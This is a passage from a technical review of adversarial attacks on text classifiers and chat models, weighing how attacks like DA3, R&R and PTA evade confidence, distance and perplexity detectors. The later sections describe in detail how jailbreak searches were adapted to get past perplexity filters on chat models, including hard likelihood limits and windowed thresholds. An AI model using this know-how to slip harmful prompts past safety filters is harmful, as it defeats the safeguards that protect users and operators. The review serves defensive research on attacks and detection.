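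| Training loss | ASR | NASR (MSP) | NASR (MD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts (DA3) | 77.17 | 54.22 | 75.06 |
| Distance part only | 98.26 | 47.27 | not reported |
| Confidence part only | 83.13 | not reported | 80.77 |
| Negative cross-entropy | 80.27 | 55.71 | 76.30 |
| Flipped-label cross-entropy | 80.89 | 63.03 | 78.04 |

By the break-even rule, the confidence term was worth adding here. BERT classifies 806 of the SST-2 reviews correctly. With the distance term alone, the attack fooled BERT on 792 of them, but the confidence detector flagged 411 of those rewrites, leaving 381 undetected. Adding the confidence term cut the successes to 622 and the flagged rewrites to 185, leaving 437 undetected, a gain of 56.

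The distance term in the loss made the attack worse. Without it, DA3 fooled BERT on 670 reviews, and the distance detector flagged 19 of them. With it, DA3 fooled BERT on 622 and the detector flagged 17, so NASR fell from 80.77% to 75.06%. No distance term could have helped much, because evading the detector every time would have gained only 19 reviews.

On the other three datasets both parts helped, usually by very little. The confidence part raised the number of undetected successes by 5 on CoLA, 3 on RTE and 6 on MRPC. The distance part added 23 on CoLA, 1 on RTE and 11 on MRPC. Its gains on CoLA and MRPC are the best evidence in its favour. On CoLA it halved the share of successes that the distance detector flagged, from 6.8% to 3.4%, while ASR fell by only 0.6 points. However, the CoLA result is subject to that dataset's problem with changed labels.

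Wang and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that accounting for distribution shift also improves ASR, but their ablations mostly don't support this. In eight comparisons (two parts of the loss on four datasets), adding a part lowered ASR four times, left it unchanged three times and raised it once.

Flipped-label cross-entropy beats the full DA3 loss on SST-2 on every measure in the table. Its NASR of 63.03% under MSP is also higher than that of any of the five rival attacks. Pushing the model towards the wrong label already produces confident errors, and flipped-label cross-entropy pushes hard when the model is confidently right, where $L_{MSP}$ is nearly flat. That may be why it did better on SST-2. The results on the other datasets are mixed. On CoLA, both simpler losses had a slightly higher NASR than DA3 under MSP and a slightly lower one under MD. DA3 had the highest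 NASR under both detectors on RTE and MRPC, though under MSP its lead over the better of the two losses was only two pairs on RTE and eleven on MRPC. Wang and colleagues judge their loss to be better in general because it wins on most datasets. In numbers of texts, however, its shortfall on SST-2 (71 reviews under MSP) is larger than its gains on the other datasets.

Training on the distance part alone gave an ASR of 98.26%, the strangest figure in the table. Nothing in that run rewarded a wrong label, yet the attack succeeded far more often than when the loss did reward one. On CoLA, the distance part alone also had a higher ASR than the full loss, and on RTE and MRPC the two tied. Success therefore seems to come mainly from the search, which keeps trying words until one works, and much less from what the adapter learned about fooling the victim model. Training on confidence might even hurt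 by concentrating the candidate list on a few words with a strong average effect, leaving less variety for the texts where those words fail, but that is a guess.

The published comparisons don't include a run with the same search and an untrained adapter, which would show how much the training adds. The nearest substitute is BERT-Attack, with an ASR of 58.44% on SST-2, but it gets its candidates from a different source than DA3 and filters them differently. The ablations also test each reduced loss only against the detector whose term is missing, so we don't know, for instance, whether dropping the distance term would have made DA3 harder for the confidence detector to catch.

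### Transfer to larger models

An attacker who can't access a model's parameters can generate rewrites against BERT and hope that they also fool that model. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a general language model that Meta released in 2023. They gave it five differently worded instructions to label the rewrites and averaged the results.

DA3 had the highest ASR on three of the four datasets:

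| Dataset | Llama 2 accuracy on originals | DA3, ASR | Best other attack, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.91 | 29.42 | 26.61 (BERT-Attack) |
| CoLA | 70.97 | 58.51 | 61.23 (DeepWordBug) |
| RTE | 57.76 | 28.95 | 24.96 (BERT-Attack) |
| MRPC | 67.94 | 17.92 | 15.47 (BERT-Attack) |

On the new model, DA3 succeeds more often than BERT-Attack, but its successful rewrites are detected about as often. On SST-2, the confidence detector flagged about 2.5% of DA3's successful rewrites and 3.0% of BERT-Attack's, which left little room for improvement. On MRPC, it flagged about 32% of DA3's and 29% of BERT-Attack's. If training had made DA3's rewrites look more normal generally, one would expect them to be harder to detect on the new model too.

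RTE is a weak test of transfer because Llama 2 labelled only 57.76% of the unmodified pairs correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, and a model that close to guessing may change its answer after any edit. DA3 leads by under three points on SST-2, which is the most informative of the four datasets because Llama 2 classifies the original reviews well.

An appendix repeats the test on Mistral 7B, another general model from 2023, with similar results. DA3 had the highest ASR on SST-2, RTE and MRPC, while TextFooler led on CoLA by less than a tenth of a point. The confidence detector flagged none of DA3's successes on SST-2. A few entries can't be right, such as DA3's ASR of 35.30% and NASR of 35.38% on MRPC, because an attack can't have more undetected successes than successes. The error is tiny, but it suggests that the averages over the five instructions don't all cover the same runs.

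Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to shared knowledge, since BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral all learned from large bodies of text. They note that BERT-Attack, which also uses BERT to suggest words, comes second in most cases. Llama 2 and Mistral are much weaker than the models of 2026, and we don't know whether DA3's rewrites would fool a current model.

### The human evaluation

Three judges read 50 pairs of original and rewritten texts from SST-2 and another 50 from MRPC. They rated grammar from 1 to 5 and labelled each text without being told which version it was. They also compared each rewrite with its original, scoring it 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous and 0 for dissimilar, and did the same for TextFooler's rewrites.

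| | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original | 4.37 | 4.86 |
| Grammar, DA3 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Correctly labelled, original | 74% | 76% |
| Correctly labelled, DA3 | 68% | 68% |
| Similarity to original, DA3 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to original, TextFooler | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The grammar scores fell by about a quarter of a point, and DA3 kept the meaning slightly better than TextFooler. It is less clear whether DA3 kept the correct label. The drop of six percentage points on SST-2 comes from three reviews out of 50. If we treat the originals and rewrites as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 18 points. The data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of more than 20 points. A loss that large would mean that many of the "successful" attacks had changed the text's correct label.

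Another concern is that the judges matched the official label on only 74% of the original reviews, whereas participants in the much larger survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues labelled 88.78% of originals correctly. Short snippets are harder to label than full reviews, which may explain some of the gap, but noisy labels make it harder to see what effect the rewriting had.

The evaluation also didn't test whether the texts looked tampered with. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this for nine other attacks. Their participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals, and the share was above 46% for every attack. DA3 changes fewer words than most attacks and might do better, but a grammar rating of 4.12 doesn't establish that, because a sentence can be grammatical and still be one that nobody would write. In one SST-2 example, DA3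 changed "you 've lost weight" to "you 've corrected weight".

### Distance terms in other attacks

DA3 seems to have no published replication, so the evidence for a loss on confidence and distance in text rests largely on one paper. Work on images suggests that the weak result for distance is not a general rule. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a distance detector caught all of the heavily altered images at a 5% false positive rate. Adding a small MD penalty to the attacker's loss reduced detection to 0%, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

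Unlike DA3, the image search could apply the penalty directly to the input it would submit, with no later step of choosing words. It also had far more room to improve, because the distance detector initially caught every image but less than 3% of the attack's successes on SST-2.

The two signals also conflict in the image results, as they did in DA3's training. A confidence detector flagged none of the images at the smallest penalty and as many as 34% at heavier ones, though the rate fell again as the penalty increased further.

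The closest later work that includes text is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. A multimodal encoder maps images, text and sound into one shared space, so that a picture of an elephant lands near the words "a photo of an elephant". The attack, called Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA), alters an image until its embedding matches a concept the attacker has chosen. Its objective is

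$$L_G(x') + \alpha L_D(x').$$

$L_G$ falls as the altered image's embedding becomes more similar to a set of texts about the target concept. $L_D$ is the average distance from that embedding to the embeddings of a set of normal images. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Zhang and colleagues choose normal images that belong to the target concept. To have a picture of a dog labelled as an elephant, PTA pulls the picture's embedding towards elephant texts and ordinary elephant pictures. DA3's distance term instead pulls towards the mean of all classes, which is no more typical of the wrong label than of the right one. PTA's two terms should therefore conflict less than DA3's.

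Some conflict remains, because encoders tend to place images and texts in somewhat different regions even when they mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues derive its cost for a simplified case in which the attacker can put the embedding anywhere. Let $\|\Delta\|$ be the distance between the average normal image and the average target text, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_T$ the spread of the images and the texts around their averages. If the detector tolerates a mean squared distance of $\beta$ from the normal images, the smallest mean squared distance to the target texts is

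$$\big(\max\{\|\Delta\| - \sqrt{\beta - \sigma_S},\; 0\}\big)^2 + \sigma_T.$$

The square root is the farthest the attacker can move from the average image without being detected. Suppose the gap is 1 and the images have a spread of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.45$, the attacker can cover half the gap, leaving a squared distance of 0.25 plus the texts' own spread. With $\beta = 0.84$, the attacker can cover 80% of the gap, leaving 0.04 plus the same spread. A stricter detector keeps the attacker further from the target, but once the tolerance is high enough for the attacker to cover the whole gap, the detector has no effect.

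The method worked well on images. Zhang and colleagues report the share of all attempts that both succeed and pass anomaly detection, the same idea as NASR. In classification, PTA averaged 98.3% with no detector and 84.2% with one, compared with 93.2% and 20.0% for an earlier attack without a distance term. Raising $\alpha$ improved evasion but lowered success somewhat, as the formula predicts.

A smaller experiment applied PTA to text, using BERT-Attack's substitutions and changing at most 10% of the tokens. Without a detector, PTA succeeded on 37.3% of classification attempts and the earlier attack on 26.0%. With a detector, PTA succeeded on 25.9% and the earlier attack on 10.5%. On sound, which an attacker can adjust in small steps as with images, PTA succeeded on 100% of attempts without a detector and 91.0% with one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower success on text to having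 few whole-word substitutions to choose from.

On text, PTA more than doubled the undetected success rate of the earlier attack, which is a more encouraging result for attackers than DA3's distance ablation. The two results aren't directly comparable, though. PTA's detectors remove the most unusual items from a small batch instead of applying a threshold set on normal text, and the earlier attack's embeddings were so far from normal that they left much room for improvement. PTA also aims at many target texts instead of one, so the distance term may account for only part of the gain.

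## Likelihood penalties and likelihood limits

DA3's loss has no penalty for odd wording such as "you 've corrected weight". A perplexity filter targets such phrases by flagging text to which a language model assigns low probability. An attacker who expects such a filter can add a penalty for improbable wording to the loss, take the text from a generator trained on real sentences, or reject every candidate whose likelihood falls below a fixed limit. Two studies on chat models, one using a penalty and the other a limit, reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether perplexity filters work.

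### A penalty on improbable tokens

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known attack with a likelihood penalty. The attack searches over a table of token probabilities, with one row for each position in the text. The classifier needs one embedding per position, so the attack gives it an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities in that row. If a row puts 0.7 on "dull" and 0.3 on "slow", the classifier receives 0.7 times the embedding of "dull" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "slow". Gradient descent can then adjust the probabilities in small steps.

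The finished text has to consist of real words, which the attack draws at random from the table. Random draws are a problem for gradient descent, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn word as it was and occasionally swaps it for another. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the draw with a smooth imitation:

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\log \pi_v + g_v)/T\big)}, \qquad g_j = -\log(-\log u_j).$$

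$\pi_j$ is the probability of token $j$, $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a temperature that sets how close the result comes to a single word. Suppose one position has three candidates:

| | "dull" | "slow" | "leaden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $\pi$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Random number $u$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Noise $g$ | 0.09 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| $\log \pi + g$ | −0.61 | 0.30 | −1.24 |
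| Weights at $T = 10$ | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Weights at $T = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Weights at $T = 0.1$ | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | under 0.0001 |

"Slow" has the highest sum, so it is chosen in this draw. With fresh noise each time, "dull" would be chosen in 50% of draws, "slow" in 30% and "leaden" in 20%, so taking the highest sum samples exactly from the original probabilities. The softmax replaces the single chosen word with a blend, and because the noise does not depend on the probabilities, a gradient can pass through the formula. At a high temperature, the blend is far from any word. Lowering the temperature brings it close to a real word but makes the gradients vary much more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

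The loss that Guo and colleagues minimise has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(\tilde\pi, y) + \lambda_{lm}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{sim}\,\rho(x, \tilde\pi)\,\big].$$

The expectation averages over the random noise. The attack loss $\ell$ compares logits, like Carlini and Wagner's, and reaches zero once a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by a margin $\kappa$. With two labels, a margin of 5 corresponds to 99.3% confidence, so this term also helps evade a confidence detector, at least for the blend. The similarity term $\rho$ grows as the meaning departs from that of the original text $x$, as measured by an automatic comparison of the two texts, token by token in context.

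The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, where a token's surprisal is the negative log of the probability a language model gives it. The surprisal of a blend is the weighted average of its candidates' surprisals. If the model gives "slow" a probability of 1 in 50, "dull" 1 in 1,000 and "leaden" 1 in 50,000, their surprisals are 3.9, 6.9 and 10.8, and the blend at $T = 1$ has a surprisal of about 5.6. Moving weight towards "slow" lowers this smoothly.

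An improbable word raises NLL by the same amount in a long review as in a short one, because NLL is a sum. Perplexity is an average, so on long texts the NLL penalty is stricter than the perplexity filter it would help to evade.

The attack reduced the accuracy of undefended BERT classifiers from 95.1% to 3.5% on news items and from 93.0% to 1.8% on long film reviews. Guo and colleagues also ran the search on GPT-2 and tried the resulting texts on BERT, whose accuracy on the film reviews fell to 8.5% after an average of 116 queries. BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% after 454 queries and needs confidence scores, whereas the transferred attack needs only labels.

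It is much less clear how much the likelihood term contributes. The only evidence is one news item about Turkey's talks with the European Union, rewritten with and without the term. The version without it contains the non-word "accessrage", while the version with it reads more smoothly but mentions "accession talks with Barcelona". The paper reports neither perplexity scores nor a test against a detector, so its results don't give a non-detectable attack success rate (NASR).

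People could usually spot the changes anyway. In more than 3,000 trials, they had ten seconds to pick which of two restaurant reviews an attack had altered. They chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 78% for BAE, which has no such loss, and the 50% expected from guessing.

An attack can also keep the text fluent and still change the correct label. One published example comes from MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits, and the second originally said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. The attack changed "no" to "varying", which removes the contradiction, so the classifier was arguably right to change its answer.

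### A penalty that switches off

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2022), in *R&R*, score whole rewrites, so they need no gradients. Their attack hides a few neighbouring words, asks BERT to fill the gap, and gives the new sentence $u$ the score

$$C(u) = w_1 \min\!\Big(1 - \tfrac{\mathrm{PPL}(u)}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)},\, 0\Big) + w_2 \min\big(\mathrm{sim}(u,x) - \phi,\, 0\big) + w_3 \min\!\Big(\max_{y' \neq y} \log p(y' \mid u) - \log p(y \mid u),\, 0\Big).$$

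Each part of the objective is at most zero and reaches zero when the sentence meets that part's standard. The standard for perplexity is the perplexity of the original sentence $x$. If $x$ has a perplexity of 40, a rewrite at 36 gets no penalty and a rewrite at 60 gets a penalty of half of $w_1$. The other standards are a minimum similarity $\phi$ and a wrong label. Like Carlini and Wagner's density term for images, the perplexity part has no further effect once the text is ordinary enough.

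The attack always accepts a change that raises the score, and it accepts one that lowers the score with probability $e^{\Delta C}$, where $\Delta C$ is the change in the score. It therefore accepts a drop of 0.5 about 61% of the time and a drop of 3 about 5% of the time. This lets the search reach better sentences by way of worse ones, and Xu and colleagues found that the attack beat a version that accepted only improvements. At regular intervals, the attack undoes every edit that the misclassification doesn't depend on, which is the "rollback" in the method's full name, rewrite and rollback.

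With a strict similarity requirement, R&R fooled BERT on 54.1% of news items, compared with 28.8% for CLARE, an attack that also takes its suggestions from a language model, and 16.8% for TextFooler. On short film reviews, R&R's successful rewrites had a typical perplexity of about 213, close to the 194 of unmodified reviews. TextFooler's were at 372. (These are exponentials of average log-perplexities, and each attack succeeded on different reviews, so the comparison is rough.)

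Xu and colleagues then applied a defence that deletes words that make a sentence improbable. The table shows the percentage attack success rate (ASR) against BERT on news topics and on a set of fake and real news.

| Attack | News topics | With filter | Share kept | Fake news | With filter | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 16.8 | 6.2 | 37 | 29.9 | 13.8 | 46 |
| CLARE | 28.8 | 5.6 | 19 | 48.9 | 19.0 | 39 |
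| R&R | 54.1 | 22.3 | 41 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 41 |

R&R has the most successes left after filtering, mainly because it had the most to begin with. The share that survives is not clearly higher than TextFooler's, even though only R&R has a perplexity term. This may be because R&R controls the perplexity of the whole sentence, while the filter checks what each word contributes to it. The R&R paper also doesn't adapt the attack to this filter, so the results give little evidence of what an informed attacker could do.

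R&R's label term reaches zero as soon as the wrong label scores higher than the correct one, so nothing pushes the text further past the decision boundary. Detectors based on confidence or embeddings may therefore still detect the text.

### Text from a generator

A generator offers a way to keep text natural without scoring its likelihood at all. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator $G$ to turn random numbers into realistic data while a second network learns to tell its output from the real thing. For text, $G$ turns a list of 100 numbers into a sentence. A further network, the inverter $I$, does the reverse and finds the numbers for a given sentence. The possible lists of numbers form the latent space, and the attack searches there:

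$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z}\, \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x).$$

The program samples points around $I(x)$, turns each into a sentence and tries it on the classifier $f$. It searches a wider area until some sentence changes the prediction, then keeps the one whose point is closest to $I(x)$. Stutz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with letters, searching over the settings of the process that draws them. They knew that process exactly, whereas Zhao and colleagues had to learn theirs from data.

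Since the circle can keep growing, the success rate matters less than how far the search has to go. Zhao and colleagues attacked classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and asked a few people about 20 of the results for each of two models:

| Victim model | Accuracy | Average distance in latent space | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
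| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 78% | 58% |

Fooling the more accurate model took larger changes, and people found the resulting sentences less grammatical and much less similar to the originals. In one case, "The man is walking his dog" became "A man is winning a race", which reads naturally but is not a small change. The method has no separate check on meaning and relies on the assumption that small moves in the latent space preserve the correct label.

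The generator also limits how realistic the output can be. In 2017, text generators were so poor that people judged between a seventh and a fifth of these sentences ungrammatical. Generators are far better now. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) reports that a third of the successful prompts from a generator-based attack on chat models passed a perplexity filter with a 1% false positive rate on real user prompts.

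### A perplexity penalty against chat models

Attacks on chat models aim to make the model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A search program adds or changes text until the model answers. The attacker usually doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original text or convince a reader, and so has far more freedom than when altering a film review. The added text is often gibberish, so a perplexity filter is an obvious defence.

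Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters on five open models of that year, each with six or seven billion parameters. The attack, a gradient-guided search over tokens, succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna 7B and 96% on Guanaco 7B. One filter measured the perplexity of the whole prompt. The other split the prompt into short windows and flagged it if any window's perplexity was too high. Both filters caught essentially every attack when the search was not designed to evade them.

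They then gave the attack a penalty:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{attack} + \alpha\, L_{PPL}.$$

This is the weighted sum from the image attacks, with perplexity in place of the detector score. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the attack's prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The attack also had no advantage at that value, since the models complied about as often with the harmful request alone. Larger values of $\alpha$ made it worse than no attack.

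Averaging explains the gap between the filters. Suppose a request has 40 tokens with an average surprise of 3, which is a perplexity of 20, and the attack adds 10 tokens with an average surprise of 7. The average over all 50 tokens is 3.8, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 45. A window containing only the added tokens has a perplexity of about 1,100.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the filter works even against an attacker who fully understands it, at least with the search methods of 2023. Research on images had found the opposite, and they attributed the difference to weak optimisers for text. They warned that this weakness might disappear quickly.

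Some of the study's results are less reassuring than its headline finding. A shorter version of the attack, with the same penalty, succeeded 52% of the time on average and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for the standard length. The study doesn't report how often a prompt did both, which NASR would measure. For the shorter version, that rate could be anywhere from zero to 32%.

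### A hard limit inside the search

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, ICML 2025) replaced the penalty with a rule. The search runs the filter on each candidate before accepting it and discards any that fail, however well they work on the chat model.

Their filter uses no neural network. It estimates how likely one token is to follow another from counts in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text:

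$$P(w_2 \mid w_1) = \frac{\text{count}(w_1 w_2)}{\text{count}(w_1)}.$$

The filter computes perplexity from how often one token follows another. If "film" occurs a million times and "director" follows it 20,000 times, the probability of "director" after "film" is 0.02. A small correction keeps pairs that never occur from getting a probability of zero. The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt and rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of normal text would pass.

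The limit is very loose. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that assigned every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. A window can therefore pass even if the pair counts predict it worse than that model would.

They ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. A second language model judged whether each answer was harmful. These are the average success rates:

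| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| Gradient-guided search | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Three attacks that aim for fluent text | 10–22% | 9–16% | 10–19% |

(For the gradient-guided search with the filter, the printed average is 9%, but the ten results behind it average 1%.)

A prompt counts as a success in the last two columns only if it also passes the filter, so these figures are NASRs at a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The unchanged random search had no undetected successes, while the adapted version kept more than 90% of its original success rate. The largest loss was on Llama 2 7B, where success fell from 82% to 63%, while on the newer Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 97% to 96%.

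The filter only slightly reduced the success rates of attacks designed to produce fluent text, but those rates were already low. An attack designed for success and then constrained by a likelihood limit succeeded about four times as often as the best of them.

However, the adapted attack did not produce natural text. On Llama 2 7B, the typical pair-based perplexity of its added text fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just low enough to pass the threshold. Llama 2's own perplexity for the same text was still about 56,000.

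### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies used the gradient-guided search, so a better optimiser can't fully explain the difference in their results. The search lost its advantage over the plain request under the penalty, but under the limit its success rate fell only from 28% to 24%. The setups did differ, since Jain and colleagues optimised their attack on two models at once, which is harder than attacking one at a time. But the optimiser clearly determines how much success there is to preserve, because random search reached 82% under the same limit, compared with 24% for the gradient-guided search.

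Even the strong attack was hard to adapt. Boreiko and colleagues report that their first attempts were weaker and that they settled on the final version after talking to the original attack's designers. Someone who stopped earlier might have concluded that the filter worked.

A penalty raises the loss for every increase in perplexity, including increases the filter would allow. Suppose the current text has a log-perplexity of 6 and the filter's threshold is 9. Candidate A lowers the attack loss by 0.4 and raises log-perplexity to 8. Candidate B lowers the attack loss by 0.1 and leaves log-perplexity at 6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, A changes the combined loss by $0.8 \times (-0.4) + 0.2 \times 2 = +0.08$ and B changes it by $-0.08$, so the penalised search chooses B. A search with a hard limit chooses A, since both candidates pass the filter and A lowers the attack loss more.

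A small $\alpha$ avoids this but may leave the finished text above the threshold. A limit prevents that because the search never accepts a text that the filter would flag. Boreiko and colleagues tried several ways of adapting the gradient-guided search, and rejecting candidates worked best.

Limits also have drawbacks. The attacker needs the filter, or a good copy of it, with the right threshold, whereas a penalty requires only a score. A search under a limit can also get stuck when every available single change fails, even if two changes together would pass. The score in R&R is a compromise between the two forms, because it adds no penalty to text that meets the standard but still lets the search pass through text that fails it.

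Boreiko and colleagues also tested whether the pair-based filter, which uses only neighbouring tokens, is easier to evade than a language model that uses all the preceding tokens. They repeated the random search on Llama 2 7B with a windowed filter like that of Jain and colleagues, which uses the chat model's own perplexity. On a subset of 50 requests, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, down from 90% with none, but evading the language-model filter took about 4.5 times as much computation.

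The threshold probably explains more of the difference in results than anything else. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. This is strict, and their windowed filter flagged about 9% of normal prompts. In the later comparison, Boreiko and colleagues set both filters to pass 99.9% of normal text. When they tightened the pair-based filter to pass only 95%, the random search struggled to exceed 25% attack success on Llama 2 7B. At that setting, their results look much more like the earlier ones, even with the stronger attack.

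No published experiment seems to have compared a penalty and a limit using the same optimiser, model, filter and threshold, so any estimate of how much each factor contributes is a matter of judgement.

### What the filters cost ordinary users

Jain and colleagues found that the whole-prompt filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions from a standard test set, and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate depended on the model, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16% with Guanaco. The researchers considered it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten and suggested passing flagged prompts on to other checks instead.

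With one million harmless messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 8.9% would produce 89,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000. An operator could plausibly use only the looser filter to block messages outright, and that is the one the adapted attack evaded.

Even the 0.1% applies only to text like the English-language collection used for the counts. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 harmful requests into twelve languages. The filter rejected one request in English, but 69% in Finnish, 60% in Hungarian, 52% in Polish, 38% in French and 29% in German. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean, perhaps because the tokeniser splits those scripts into very small pieces that often occur together. The filter responds to wording, not intent, so it would probably reject harmless messages in each language about as often. Including more languages in the counts should help, though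 it might also give attackers more pairs to use.

### Measurements from 2026

Boreiko and colleagues directly attacked models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters. They also tried prompts built against Llama 2 7B on six other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The prompts often worked on most of these, and least often on Llama 3.1 405B. All six date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study shows how a current frontier model would respond. Newer work has mostly tested the filters. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran a perplexity filter on publicly circulating jailbreak prompts written in fluent language. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials, although nobody had optimised the prompts against it.

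In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 prompts from five automated attacks, some of which explicitly aim for low perplexity. They paired these with 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen to have about the same distribution of perplexities as the more fluent attacks. On Llama 2 7B, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC of 46, slightly worse than guessing. The matching makes a result near 50 almost inevitable, so this doesn't show how well a perplexity filter would work on real traffic, where most harmless prompts may have lower perplexity.

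The windowed filter is the more informative case, because the prompts were matched on overall perplexity but not on the worst window. Its best version scored an F1 of 0.74. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, and a perfect detector scores 1. In a benchmark where half the prompts are attacks, flagging every prompt would score 0.67.

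## What remains detectable when one statistic has been matched

Suppose an attacker has given adversarial reviews the same average perplexity as normal ones. The two invented sets below both average 60.

| | Perplexity of each text | Mean | Standard deviation | Words that repeat an earlier word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reviews | 20, 40, 60, 120 | 60 | 37 | 20% |
| Adversarial reviews | 56, 59, 61, 64 | 60 | 3 | 50% |

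A filter that rejects perplexities above 130 accepts all eight reviews. But the perplexities of the adversarial reviews lie much closer together, and half the words in those reviews are repeats. A defender can notice the repetition in a single text, but needs several texts from the same source to notice the narrow spread, because a perplexity of 59 is not unusual by itself.

The attacker may have reached 60 by repeating words. Language models give high probability to words that have just occurred, so repeated words can offset strange ones in the average surprisal. For example, two tokens with a surprisal of 10 and eight with a surprisal of 2.5 average 4, the same as ten tokens at 4.

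A text evades a filter if it scores below the threshold, but it is in-distribution only if it resembles normal text on every statistic, including those the attacker never considered. Most experiments on text fall between these two standards. An attack improves one score, and the researchers check what happens to the others.

### Pushing texts deeper into the wrong class

Robust density estimation (RDE), which checks a text's embedding, is good at detecting attacks that stop at the decision boundary. Yoo and colleagues simulated a partly informed attacker, which therefore keeps replacing words until the wrong label's probability exceeds 90%. The table shows each detector's AUC on IMDB's long film reviews, first for the ordinary attack and then the stronger one.

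| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDE | 97.7 → 94.7 | 98.6 → 92.9 | 95.2 → 92.4 | 97.2 → 92.0 |
| Plain density | 94.5 → 93.0 | 94.0 → 90.4 | 92.4 → 90.7 | 93.3 → 90.1 |
| Word frequency (FGWS) | 87.1 → 87.9 | 88.0 → 90.5 | 90.8 → 92.2 | 93.6 → 95.3 |
| Perplexity | 76.9 → 79.0 | 78.4 → 84.4 | 71.7 → 73.7 | 76.1 → 81.7 |

(The paper prints a drop of 5.0 points for RDE in the second column, but its own AUCs give 5.7.)

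The two embedding-based detectors got worse in every column, and the two that look for odd wording got better, probably because the attack raises the model's confidence by making more substitutions, each of which adds a rare or improbable word. In the last column, FGWS overtook RDE. TextFooler also needed about a quarter more queries against RoBERTa.

Yoo and colleagues then tried to repair RDE by adjusting the victim model. They took 80 adversarial texts from the ordinary attack and briefly trained the model to give every label about the same probability on them, which moves their embeddings away from both classes. This recovered 28% to 64% of the AUC that RDE had lost. Against TextFooler on BERT, for example, the AUC rose from 94.7 to 95.6. RoBERTa's accuracy on normal reviews hardly changed. The defender doesn't need examples of the stronger attack, but an attacker who learned of the adjustment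 could attack the adjusted model.

The strongest attack in the study evaded RDE but damaged the text's grammar, fluency and meaning. It continued until the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached 99%. It had no term that penalised clumsy wording, so an attack that also optimised for fluency might do less damage.

### Does evasion have to damage the text?

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) ran similar attacks in *ADDMU* and found almost no damage to the text. On most datasets, they too required the model to give the wrong label a probability of at least 90%. On SST-2's short film reviews, the ratio of grammatical errors in the rewrites to those in the originals rose only from 1.117 to 1.129. People's ratings of how well the rewrites preserved meaning fell from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5.

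The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the damage that Yoo and colleagues describe comes from the attack that went on to 99%. And the texts of Yin and colleagues did change in a way that a perplexity filter could detect. These are their results for TextFooler against BERT on SST-2, with detection rates (DR) at a 10% false positive rate:

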